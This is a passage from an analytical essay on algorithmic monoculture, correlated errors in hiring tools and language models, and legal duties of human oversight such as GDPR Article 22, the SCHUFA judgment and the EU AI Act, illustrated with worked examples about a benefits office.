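In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) examined who was affected by this variation, using 383,080 initial bond decisions that 563 judges made about male defendants between July 2009 and June 2013. She tested three explanations for why judges overrode the lenient default more often for Black defendants: that the charges and criminal histories differed, that Black and white defendants came before different judges, and that the same judge treated them differently.

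Charges and criminal histories explained little of the change. For low-risk defendants, most of it came from which judges they faced, because judges in whiter counties responded more strongly to the new default. This can widen a racial gap even if every judge treats both races alike. Suppose two counties each have one judge, and both judges release 30% of defendants without bail money. After the new default, the judge in one county, with 900 white and 100 Black defendants, raises this to 60%. The judge in the other, with 500 of each, raises it only to 40%. Across both counties, the rate rises from 30% for both groups to 53% for white defendants and 43% for Black defendants.

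For moderate-risk defendants, a gap remained even when Albright compared decisions by the same judge in the same month. She proposes that a judge may read "moderate risk" as a worse sign in a Black defendant than in a white one, but calls the evidence suggestive. Judges may also have reacted to facts missing from her data. The findings come from conference slides and cover only men.

Kentucky had been scoring defendants since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, so judges could already have consulted the scores before 2011. That year, the state began requiring judges to consider the scores and attached a default to them. Other courts also seem to use scores inconsistently. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025) found uneven use among the people who work in American pretrial hearings.

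A shared score may therefore leave much of the old noise in place. It can also make the remaining differences harder to see, because every defendant's file in Kentucky shows a score computed the same way.

### Four refusals

If one institution makes a mistake, the person affected can often try another. Suppose four lenders each reject 40% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all four reject a given applicant is 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. If all four use the same model with the same threshold, the chance is 40%. Each lender still rejects 40% of applicants, so no lender's own figures would show the change.

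Algorithmic monoculture is the use of the same or similar algorithms by many decision-makers. It is suspected of causing outcome homogenization, in which the same people receive the same result from many decision-makers more often than they would if the decisions were independent. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) examined whether monoculture has this effect.

However, lenders' decisions can be correlated even if the lenders share nothing. Suppose half of applicants are in poor financial shape, and each lender rejects 60% of them and 20% of the others. The overall rejection rate is still 40%, but four lenders with separate models would unanimously reject 6.6% of applicants, instead of the 2.6% expected if their decisions were independent. This is because all four can tell that some applicants are riskier. Unanimous rejection is a problem when it comes from a shared mistake. If each lender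 wrongly rejects one in ten creditworthy applicants, four lenders with independent errors would all reject one in 10,000 creditworthy applicants, while four using the same model would all reject one in ten.

### When a better test makes hiring worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that lenders or employers who share an algorithm can make worse decisions overall, even when it is more accurate than each firm's own. This can happen without any unexpected shock or breakdown.

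In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order, and each can use its own test or a more accurate public one. A small example shows how the result arises. Three people apply, and one is outstanding. Each firm's own test ranks her first two times in three, and a vendor's test does so four times in five. When a test doesn't rank her first, it is equally likely to rank her second or last. The firms' own tests err independently of each other and of the vendor's.

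| Firm 1's test | Firm 2's test | Firm 1 hires her | Firm 2 hires her | Neither hires her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 45.8% | 45.8% | 8.3% |
| Vendor's | Own | 54.2% | 40.8% | 5.0% |
| Vendor's | Vendor's | 45.0% | 45.0% | 10.0% |

If both firms use the vendor's test, they hire the top two people on a single list, and they miss her whenever she is last on it. If they use their own tests, the second firm independently assesses anyone the first firm overlooked. Each firm still does better with the vendor's test, whatever the other does. The test raises a firm's chance of hiring her from 45.8% to 54.2% if the other firm uses its own test, and from 40.8% to 45.0% if the other uses the vendor's. So both buy it, and each ends up slightly worse off than if neither had, with a 45.0% chance of hiring her instead of 45.8%.

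The loss in this example is small, and Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof shows that a loss is possible but doesn't show that it is common or large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on how much a hiring market can lose when firms follow advice out of self-interest. It concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in markets that fit its model, but leaves open how large the loss could be in other models.

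Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, also describe how a single test could keep the benefits of several different ones. A vendor could combine many independent algorithms into an "ensemble", for example by averaging the scores they give each candidate. This could do at least as well as firms using those algorithms separately, but only if the algorithms made different mistakes, and Hedden and Raghavan doubt whether it is practical.

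### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) follows the same applicants through many employers' screening software, which nobody could do until recently. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for other employers. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

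Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 of the client's current employees in the relevant role from that of random people in the pymetrics database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and recommended those above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications were not recommended. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejections because each position received an average of 2,404 applications, too many for people to read.

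The researchers found 42 models that more than one employer used, but few people applied to two employers that shared a model. More often, applications were linked because pymetrics kept a person's game results and reused them if that person applied to another employer within 330 days. Someone who played badly because they were tired could therefore have the same results used in every such application during that period.

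Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, the figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough because rejection rates differed between positions. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rate to calculate the share of applicants who would be rejected everywhere if decisions were independent, and the observed share was significantly higher for every number of applications.

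Bommasani and colleagues then looked for the same pattern among employers that did not share a vendor. They used the roughly 83,000 fictitious applications that Kline, Rose and Walters had sent to 108 large American companies between 2019 and 2021. They grouped the résumés by name, sex, race and several other features, and treated each group as one applicant. About as many of these applicants were rejected by every company as independent decisions would predict (p = 0.69).

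The contrast is weaker evidence about monoculture than it appears. Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be similarly appealing to employers, so the companies had little reason to agree about which ones to reject. Real applicants differ in ways that many employers would notice, so separate vendors might also have rejected some of the pymetrics applicants repeatedly, just as the four lenders can all tell that some borrowers are riskier. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability, and say they cannot tell whether those rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well. Their study shows that outcomes were more alike than chance would produce, but not how much of the excess came from sharing a vendor.

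Because the models always produce the same result from the same gameplay, the researchers could also examine what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They ran 495 models on a random sample of applicants and obtained results for 939. All 939 applicants would have received a recommendation from somewhere, and even the least successful would have received 52. Since people don't apply for 495 jobs, the researchers then limited each person to positions linked to their own by shared applicants, assuming that people with similar interests apply for similar jobs. On that assumption, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent. A recommendation only gets an application to a recruiter, so a job offer would take more applications.

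The study also found racial differences that don't show up in the vendor's overall figures. US regulators look into hiring when one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most selected group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, so the overall figures don't seem to call for scrutiny.

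Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately:

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions below the 80% standard | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Applicants who applied to at least one of them | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to them | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations at the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

An average across positions can hide such gaps when they run in opposite directions. Suppose 70% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants are recommended for a job at one employer, while 30% and 50% are recommended for a job at another. If each group's applicants are split equally between the two jobs, both groups have an overall rate of 50%, but Black applicants for the second job face a serious disadvantage. The law concerns that job, and the advantage at the first employer doesn't help them get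 it.

About 60% of applicants gave no information on race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants gave it, so they think they probably understated the problem. Falling below the 80% standard can prompt an investigation but doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The games contained no obvious demographic information, and pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model before using it.

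### Language models that make the same mistakes

An institution worried about relying on one vendor could buy a second opinion from another, but this helps only if the second model makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on test questions and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer.

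Some of this agreement has an obvious cause. Two Llama models, one apparently built on the other, chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22% of that test. More accurate models also made more similar errors. Institutions that each choose the best model they can find may therefore make similar mistakes even if they choose different suppliers.

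Results from October 2026 suggest the problem persists. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found that models answering a question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer.

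Weak models outvoting strong ones may explain part of this result, but cannot easily explain all of it. If 15 models made independent errors and each was right only 75% of the time, the majority would still be right about 98% of the time. Some wrong answers are also tempting to everyone, and human examinees probably share mistakes too. A fair comparison would measure how often 15 lawyers choose the same wrong option.

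The value of a second tool to the benefits office depends almost entirely on how many errors it shares with the first. If two tools each get 5% of claims wrong independently, both are wrong on 25 of the month's 10,000 claims. If the second tool repeats 60% of the first one's errors, both are wrong on 300, and their agreement on those claims would reassure the official who should be checking them.

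### Whether consistent exclusion is a wrong

A person rejected everywhere because of a shared mistake is clearly worse off, but it is less clear that anyone has wronged her. An employer who rejects an applicant for a bad reason, such as disliking the typeface of her application, may not have owed her the job. Creel and Hellman (2021) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that arbitrary decisions are a moral concern only in special circumstances.

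Those circumstances arise when the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, make decisions in many places. Managers each have their own quirks, so someone rejected because of one manager's quirks has a good chance with the next. A standard system applies the same quirks everywhere, and a person it rejects may lose access to a whole range of opportunities. On this view, the exclusion is wrong because it is so broad, whether or not the people excluded share a race or sex. A system could pass every comparison between groups while repeatedly rejecting the same individuals.

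Hedden and Raghavan find this unconvincing for hiring, mainly because the number of jobs does not depend on the software. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without a job whether employers use one algorithm or 90. Rejection by one firm also does not mean rejection by all, because the runner-up for one job moves to the top of the list for the next. Monoculture changes who goes without a job, but they see no general reason to think it makes the result worse.

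They apply the same reasoning to whole groups. A single algorithm with an extreme bias against a group would shut out all of its members, while a mixture of algorithms might let some of them through. But a group can also lose out under a mixture, even if no algorithm ranks its members last, because each algorithm ranks someone else first. Which system is more dangerous depends on how biased the available algorithms are. A bias in one shared algorithm should also be easier to find than one that emerges from the interaction of many.

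They argue that the same people would not lose year after year, because any decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and experience. Under a single algorithm, a change in who ranks last always changes who goes without a job, while under several algorithms it may not. The pymetrics practice of reusing game results for 330 days shows that real systems can be slower to respond.

The argument about a fixed number of jobs does not apply to most decisions in a benefits office. Everyone who qualifies is legally entitled to the money, so refusing one eligible claimant does not make room for another. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that if institutions accept everyone above a fixed score, fewer people succeed with at least one of them under a shared algorithm. They dismiss this for hiring because it would imply that using more algorithms creates more jobs. But for benefits, bail and to some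 extent credit, more people can succeed. If the housing, childcare and heating schemes in one city all take their income figure from the same tool, a claimant whose loan repayment is wrongly counted as income can lose all three.

Creel and Hellman's argument is therefore strongest where people are entitled to what they request. But in those cases, one wrongful refusal already wrongs the claimant, even if every other agency would have treated her properly. When agencies share a tool, they repeat the wrongful refusal, which adds to the harm and leaves her no alternative.

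### Drawing lots

In later work that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel proposes that employers add some randomness to their screening. She argues that people could reasonably object to a system that excludes them everywhere if a cheap, workable alternative would reduce such exclusion instead of shifting it onto others.

Suppose four employers use the same tool and consider everyone who scores at least 50. All four reject an applicant who scores 48, although the tool may be unable to distinguish her reliably from someone who scores 52. If each employer instead drew lots among applicants scoring between 40 and 60, giving each a 50% chance, she would have a 94% chance of being considered by at least one. The applicant with 52, who was previously certain to be considered, would also have a 94% chance. This works only if the employers draw separately, because a shared draw would again reject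 the same people everywhere.

Supporters of adding randomness also appeal to fairness. The philosopher John Broome argued that people with equal claims to something that cannot be divided should have equal chances of getting it, and that those with stronger claims should have better chances. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the best-qualified applicant may simply deserve the job. Even if Broome is right, adding randomness can make a decision less fair. If two people's claims would justify chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job to the first person is closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

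Drawing lots therefore makes most sense near the threshold, where the tool's scores reveal little about who is better. Unlike with the noise in human officials' decisions, the institution chooses where chance applies and knows the odds, and a surname cannot influence the draw. Employers would also learn how some of the people just below the threshold perform, which they cannot discover while the tool rejects all of them.

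A benefits office could choose files at random for an official to decide without seeing the tool's recommendation, although it could not decently refuse eligible people at random. If it did this each month for 200 of its 10,000 claims, with officials right 85% of the time and the tool 95%, they would disagree on about 37 files. The office could investigate those 37 before sending any letters. The tool would be wrong in about eight of them, which would give the office a monthly sample of errors that its ordinary records do not show.

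## Legal duties of human oversight and the assumptions behind them

A benefits office could use a blind sample like this to find out how often its tool misleads its officials. Lawmakers have often set a simpler requirement, that a person take part in the decision. Their rules differ in when they apply and how much that person must do.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on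 a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

The word "solely" gives institutions an obvious way to avoid Article 22. The article would apply if the benefits office let its software refuse claims alone. But if an official signs each refusal without opening the file, the office can argue that a person decided and that Article 22 gives the claimant nothing. The claimant would normally still have an ordinary right of appeal, but could have fewer rights than if the software had decided alone.

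In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this argument harder to defend in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The case was the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22 (Verfassungsblog, 2023). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that predicts how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

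The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that otherwise nobody would have to explain the score, because the agency could say that it had decided nothing and the bank generally would not have the information. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. They held that a national law authorising automated decisions must give people at least the rights to human intervention, to be heard and to challenge the result.

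The judgment sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. In the earlier example, benefits officials reversed 30% of the tool's wrong recommendations and 2% of its right ones, so 994 of the 1,100 flagged claims (90%) still ended in refusal. Lawyers could dispute whether that is "almost all". As with the Polish and Spanish override rates, the figure alone does not show how much the score determined the outcome. Part of the reasoning also depends on the agency and the bank being separate, and an office that both calculates the score and decides the claim cannot say that somebody else has the information.

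### The only bias that the AI Act names

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Under *Article 14*, the European Commission's consolidated text of the provision, providers (the companies or bodies that develop these systems) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. A reviewer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The reviewer must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

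None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law covers.

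Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they note that the Act names no other. An earlier European Parliament opinion mentioned experiments on automation bias, but the final law offers no such explanation.

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly object that the duty should not fall on the provider, or at least not on the provider alone. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, controls workload, training and the working environment, which also affect how far people defer. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but that duty does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts should read it together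 with the article that sets out the provider's duty, so that deployers also have to make their reviewers aware of the bias. They call this reading plausible, but no court has yet had to decide on it.

They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as just a duty to notify users. For example, the vendor of the benefits tool could put a warning about automation bias on the login page, and the office could still give each official 25 files a day.

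Because the Act names only excessive reliance, a cautious provider may also design a screen that encourages too many overrides, while the office and its claimants bear the consequences of the mistaken ones. Suppose the new design makes officials twice as likely to override recommendations, so that they reverse 60% of wrong ones and 4% of right ones. They now correct 300 errors a month and create 380. This leaves 580 errors, compared with 540 before the redesign and 500 with no review. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have chosen to tolerate such mistakes to keep decisions with humans.

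### Meaningful involvement in Britain and the United States

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, as EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* records. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. A minister can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

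The new wording makes it harder to rely on a human sign-off given without real review, but the Act also relaxed the underlying rule. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by automated means if they inform people, let them respond, and give them access to human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

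Rules that California's privacy regulator finalised in 2025 for businesses count a person as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An official who signs what is on the screen would fail this test, because he has analysed nothing else. The scope of California's 2026 law on dismissals by AI alone also depends on what counts as a human decision. It would cover fewer dismissals if a manager could do very little and still count as having decided.

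Other states are adding duties for public bodies. According to a policy brief that Spatola cites, Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are building frameworks that combine inventories of systems, impact assessments, central governance and human review. Spatola warns that policymakers "may confuse human presence with human judgment".

### What review depends on

The case for requiring a reviewer is rarely set out in full. As a safeguard against a tool's errors, it needs five premises:

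1. The reviewer has evidence about the case that does not come from the tool's output.
2. The reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones.
3. The reviewer has the time and authority to act on that judgement.
4. The reviewer's changes do more good than harm.
5. Someone would notice if any of this stopped being true.

A weakness at any point limits what the others can achieve. The benefits office wrongly flags 300 eligible people a month. Suppose their files pass through review like this:

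| Stage | Wrongly flagged files that remain |
|---|---|
| All wrongly flagged files | 300 |
| The file contains evidence of the mistake | 180 |
| The official has time to look for it | 90 |
| He recognises what it means | 45 |
| He overrides the recommendation | 30 |

The office corrects one wrongful refusal in ten, although no single stage loses more than half of the files. It would correct 60 if training enabled officials to recognise every mistake they looked at, or if they had time to examine every file without that training. Even if officials did everything perfectly, 120 wrongful refusals would still go out, because nothing in those files shows that the tool is wrong.

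Legal rules do little to ensure that reviewers have evidence beyond the system's output. Article 14 of the AI Act concerns the reviewer's understanding of the system and its output, and does not require access to other evidence about the case. California's rules go further by requiring reviewers to analyse other relevant information, but reviewers can only analyse what they have. Staff at the Allegheny County hotline could open the original records, while the official reviewing the brother's loan had only the bank data that had misled the tool.

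The AI Act relies on people's understanding and awareness to tell wrong outputs from right ones. Participants in several experiments described earlier already met that standard. The students in Skitka's and Manzey's experiments had warnings, and the physicians in Pakistan had training, but many of them still followed wrong outputs. None of these experiments included a group without the warning or training, so awareness may still have helped, but it was not enough to make people reliable.

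Reviewers' time and authority depend on their employer. Polish counsellors had about five minutes for each unemployed person, and according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Oversight groups can also lack formal authority over the system as a whole. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades after the pandemic closed schools, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm worked. The AI Act requires deployers to give reviewers authority and "necessary support", which could include time, but it sets no minimum.

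The fourth premise, that reviewers' changes do more good than harm, has the weakest support. In a study by Angelova and colleagues, most bail judges made worse predictions than the tool, though about a tenth made better ones. Reviewers may also pursue aims other than protecting the person affected. The EDPS describes research by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending saw recommendations either from a system designed to reduce bias or from one without that design. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Time and authority would not have changed this, since these reviewers were doing what they thought their employer wanted.

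The welfare scandals in Michigan, the Netherlands and the UK are strong evidence against assuming that human overseers will notice failures. Claimants, journalists and auditors did much to expose the failures in these cases.

### Proving that a person really decided

Regulators have no agreed standard for proving that human oversight is real. The EDPS comes closest in its 2025 paper, but it presents the paper as practical guidance, not legal interpretation. It concludes that regulators and organisations urgently need standard ways to measure how well oversight works.

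It adopts four necessary conditions from Sterz and colleagues (2024). A reviewer needs a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override when appropriate, and "fitting intentions", meaning a real commitment to reducing risks to the people affected. The office can show that reviewers have a means of intervening by demonstrating the override button, but it is much harder to show that they have fitting intentions, as the hiring and lending experiment suggests.

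The EDPS recommends regular external audits that cover the people as well as the software. Auditors would check how much staff depend on the output, whether they see it before or after forming their own view, whether the screen and the schedule allow them to intervene, and whether the organisation welcomes challenges. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to presume that the process is automated and supervise it accordingly. The organisation would then have to show that its officials make the decisions, rather than the claimant having to show that they don't.

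Whoever bears the burden of proof in court could find it hard to meet. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that awareness is a state of mind, and that one wrong decision rarely shows bias because careful reviewers also make mistakes. Psychologists detect automation bias through experiments, but re-enacting an office's procedure for a lawsuit would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of review, including when officials opened and signed files.

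Such records can disprove oversight more easily than they can prove it. If an official signed 200 refusals in an average of 20 seconds each, and each set of bank statements takes two minutes to read, he cannot have read most of them. Even if he spent five minutes on each file, he may have looked at the evidence without taking it in, as some students in the spacecraft experiment seem to have done.

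A court would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Langer and colleagues, in which a provider calls its hiring tool fair if it meets the 80% standard for selection rates. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool fails the standard. With groups this small, inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so a reviewer may reasonably judge that the process was fair. Article 14 requires her to protect fundamental rights, which EU courts assess more by context than by a fixed ratio. If she accepts the shortlist, a court cannot tell from the numbers whether she deferred to the tool or disagreed with the provider's definition of fairness.

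Court decisions often have no outside standard to be measured against. The only way to test a judgment is through another legal procedure, such as an appeal.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that these policies assume, without testing it, that people can perform the oversight expected of them, while the evidence suggests that they cannot. He argues that this makes the policies harmful as well as ineffective. Instead of defending a faulty or controversial tool, an agency can promise that a person will check its output. If the tool then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the person assigned to check it, who is in the position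 that Elish calls the moral crumple zone.

His reading of the evidence is somewhat too pessimistic as a general claim. The best bail judges improved on their tool, and hotline staff in Allegheny County caught some of the wrong scores their tool produced. But those examples do not justify the policies, because a legislature that requires a reviewer everywhere has no reason to expect every agency to have Allegheny's staff and records.

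The claim that oversight legitimises bad tools is harder to test, because nobody can observe which tools an agency would have abandoned if it could not have promised a human check. But the kind of argument that worries Green is easy to find. SCHUFA said that its customers made the decisions. HMRC told auditors that it used no automated decision-making, since staff suspended each payment by hand. The EDPS shares Green's concern and cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. Its providers reportedly assumed that doctors would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to do so. The EDPS bases this account on a blog post, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

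Green proposes to move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify doing so and present evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The agency could go ahead only after the public or its representatives had reviewed and approved the justification.

The benefits office might do this by giving officials several hundred old claims with known answers, some with wrong recommendations attached, and publishing how many errors they caught and how many they created. Given the figures above, the office would find that reviewing unflagged claims makes its decisions less accurate, and it could drop that part of the review before any claimant depended on it. If the law instead required a person to check every claim, the office would have to review the unflagged ones despite the loss of accuracy.

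Prior approval takes time, and the delay also harms people. If unaided officials make 1,500 errors a month, and officials with the tool make 540, each month of delay results in 960 avoidable errors. However, the office can know these numbers only if it has already done the kind of test that Green wants. A more serious problem is that officials who are new to the tool and know they are being tested will probably catch more errors than they would a year later. The office would have to repeat the test during use, and a legislature that has already approved the tool may be reluctant to reconsider it.

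Removing human reviewers without adding another safeguard could also be worse than keeping weak ones. Officials who catch only 30 of 300 wrongful refusals still protect the income of those 30 people. In Australia, the Royal Commission considered the removal of people from an existing process a key factor in the harm. Green's proposal avoids this danger only if institutions adopt the new safeguards before they abandon human oversight. The EDPS wants public evaluation and approval in addition to human oversight, and bans on systems that violate the law or fundamental rights.

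### What the claimant is owed

Human review may serve purposes other than catching errors. Someone who loses her income through a state decision may want to know the reasons, reply to them, and have a person take responsibility for what happened to her, even if the decision was correct. If the state owes her these things because of what it is doing to her, it still owes them when a study shows that reviewers do not improve accuracy. This argument is strongest in court, where there is no outside standard of correctness and the acceptability of a judgment depends in large part on the fairness of the hearing.

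However, this kind of respect requires contact. The official who signs 25 files a day never speaks to the claimant, gives her no reasons of his own and does not hear hers. She may not know that he exists, and his signature gives her no dignity. An argument from dignity therefore supports giving her someone to talk to before or after a refusal, but not having an official silently review the 8,900 claims that the tool would pay, since those claimants have nothing to object to.

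A society also has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a human decision. Suppose a tool working alone would wrongly refuse 200 people and a caseworker who listens to everyone would wrongly refuse 220. Some claimants would still prefer the hearing, but the 20 additional people lose money they are entitled to and did not agree to that risk. An office can often avoid this conflict by letting the tool's approvals stand and offering a hearing to anyone it is about to refuse.

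Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that research on human oversight centres on the wrong person. Researchers study whether a judge, physician or caseworker still exercises sound judgement when using an AI system. Ji thinks they should also study whether the person subject to the decision has room to understand, question and reshape it. AI systems influence decisions long before anyone signs them, by turning need into a predicted cost or merit into a score, and a professional who weighs the score carefully may never question that conversion.

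Ji also criticizes "recourse", a branch of research on telling people what they could change to get a different result. Such advice comes after someone else has set the target. The office would be offering recourse if it told the claimant that she would qualify with fewer unexplained deposits, but she needs to be able to say that the deposits were never income.

This philosophical preprint has no new data and discusses oversight only briefly, because its main subject is how AI shapes major choices about work and life. But the benefits case supports its central point. The claimant knew the missing fact about the loan, while the tool and the official did not. If the office wrote to all 1,100 flagged people before refusing them, and half of the 300 eligible ones replied with a convincing explanation, it would avoid 150 wrongful refusals, five times as many as the officials in the table above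 prevented.

The other 150 would include people who were ill, had moved house or could not follow the letter. Ji stresses that disadvantaged people are the least able to bear the consequences of a wrong decision, and the same people often find it hardest to contest one. A duty to contest in effect moves the work of checking from the office to them. They also need to know what to contest. The woman who challenged SCHUFA knew her score but not what had produced it, so she could not have shown that a particular factor was wrong.

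If the person who hears the objection also sees the flag first and has the same 20 minutes, they may defer to the tool as the first official did, even though the file now includes the claimant's explanation.

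## Remedies that have been tested

Researchers have tried to stop reviewers from deferring to wrong automated outputs by training them, adding a second person, making them answer for their decisions, and changing what they see and when. Most of these tests lasted a single session, so they provide little evidence about whether a remedy still works after a year of routine use.

### Training, warnings and a second person

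Skitka first compared students with and without an automated aid, then used the same flight display to test what would reduce their errors. Of the 144 students in the later experiment, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives, and Skitka gave the students the same warnings about it.

The students received one of three kinds of training. For half of them, the word "Verify" also appeared with each directive.

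| What Skitka told the students | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check directives against the instruments | 3.84 |
| They had to check directives against the instruments | 3.31 |
| They had to check, because people rely too much on aids and make omission and commission errors | 2.59 |

Students who were taught about automation bias made about a third fewer commission errors than those given the mildest instruction, but they still followed 43% of the wrong directives. The "Verify" prompt had no significant effect. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and no kind of training changed that.

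This is probably because a directive gives a trained person something to check, while an event the aid misses gives no cue. To catch it, the student has to keep watching every gauge while steering. Similarly, a benefits official who has learned about automation bias might open the bank statements when the tool flags a claim, but he has no particular reason to open them for the 8,900 claims it doesn't flag.

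A short briefing is easy to provide, but these students had theirs just before the test, so the experiment does not show whether the effect lasts. Skitka also counted only omission and commission errors, so we cannot tell whether the trained students rejected more correct directives. Longer training may not be enough either, since the physicians in Pakistan did worse with faulty advice despite 20 hours of training.

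Adding a second person did not help. In each pair, one student flew the aircraft and pressed the buttons, while the other helped watch for events and worked through multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. In the published version of the study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that pairs and people working alone were equally likely to miss events and to follow wrong directives. With 48 crews of each kind, the sample could have been too small to detect a small benefit. But earlier research had found that people often make less effort in a group, and in one study groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen.

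The pairs shared a display and an aid, so their results are weaker evidence about two reviewers who work separately. Suppose two officials each review all 1,100 flagged claims, each reverses 30% of the wrong recommendations and 2% of the right ones, and the office pays if either of them overrides. If their judgements are independent, the office corrects 153 of the 300 wrongful refusals, compared with 90 under a single official, and pays 32 ineligible people rather than 16. If the second official sees a colleague's signature and assumes that the colleague has checked, the office could pay for twice the work and gain almost nothing.

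### Accountability

Making reviewers answer for their decisions is supposed to give them a reason to check. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this with pilots flying simulated flights in computerised cockpits. The researchers varied the demands on pilots to account for their performance and found no significant effect.

Some pilots did feel accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation. They were more likely to double-check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. Mosier and colleagues found this link only afterwards, by comparing pilots who already differed. The experiment's demands for accountability did not produce the same behaviour. Conscientious people may both feel accountable and check more, in which case an employer could not produce that behaviour by demanding accountability either.

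Pilots who described their decisions afterwards tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An office that requires officials to write down what they checked may therefore receive sincere accounts of checks that never happened. Accountability can also give officials more reason to approve an automated recommendation, if the office blames them more for a mistaken override than for a mistaken approval.

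### Judging before seeing the recommendation

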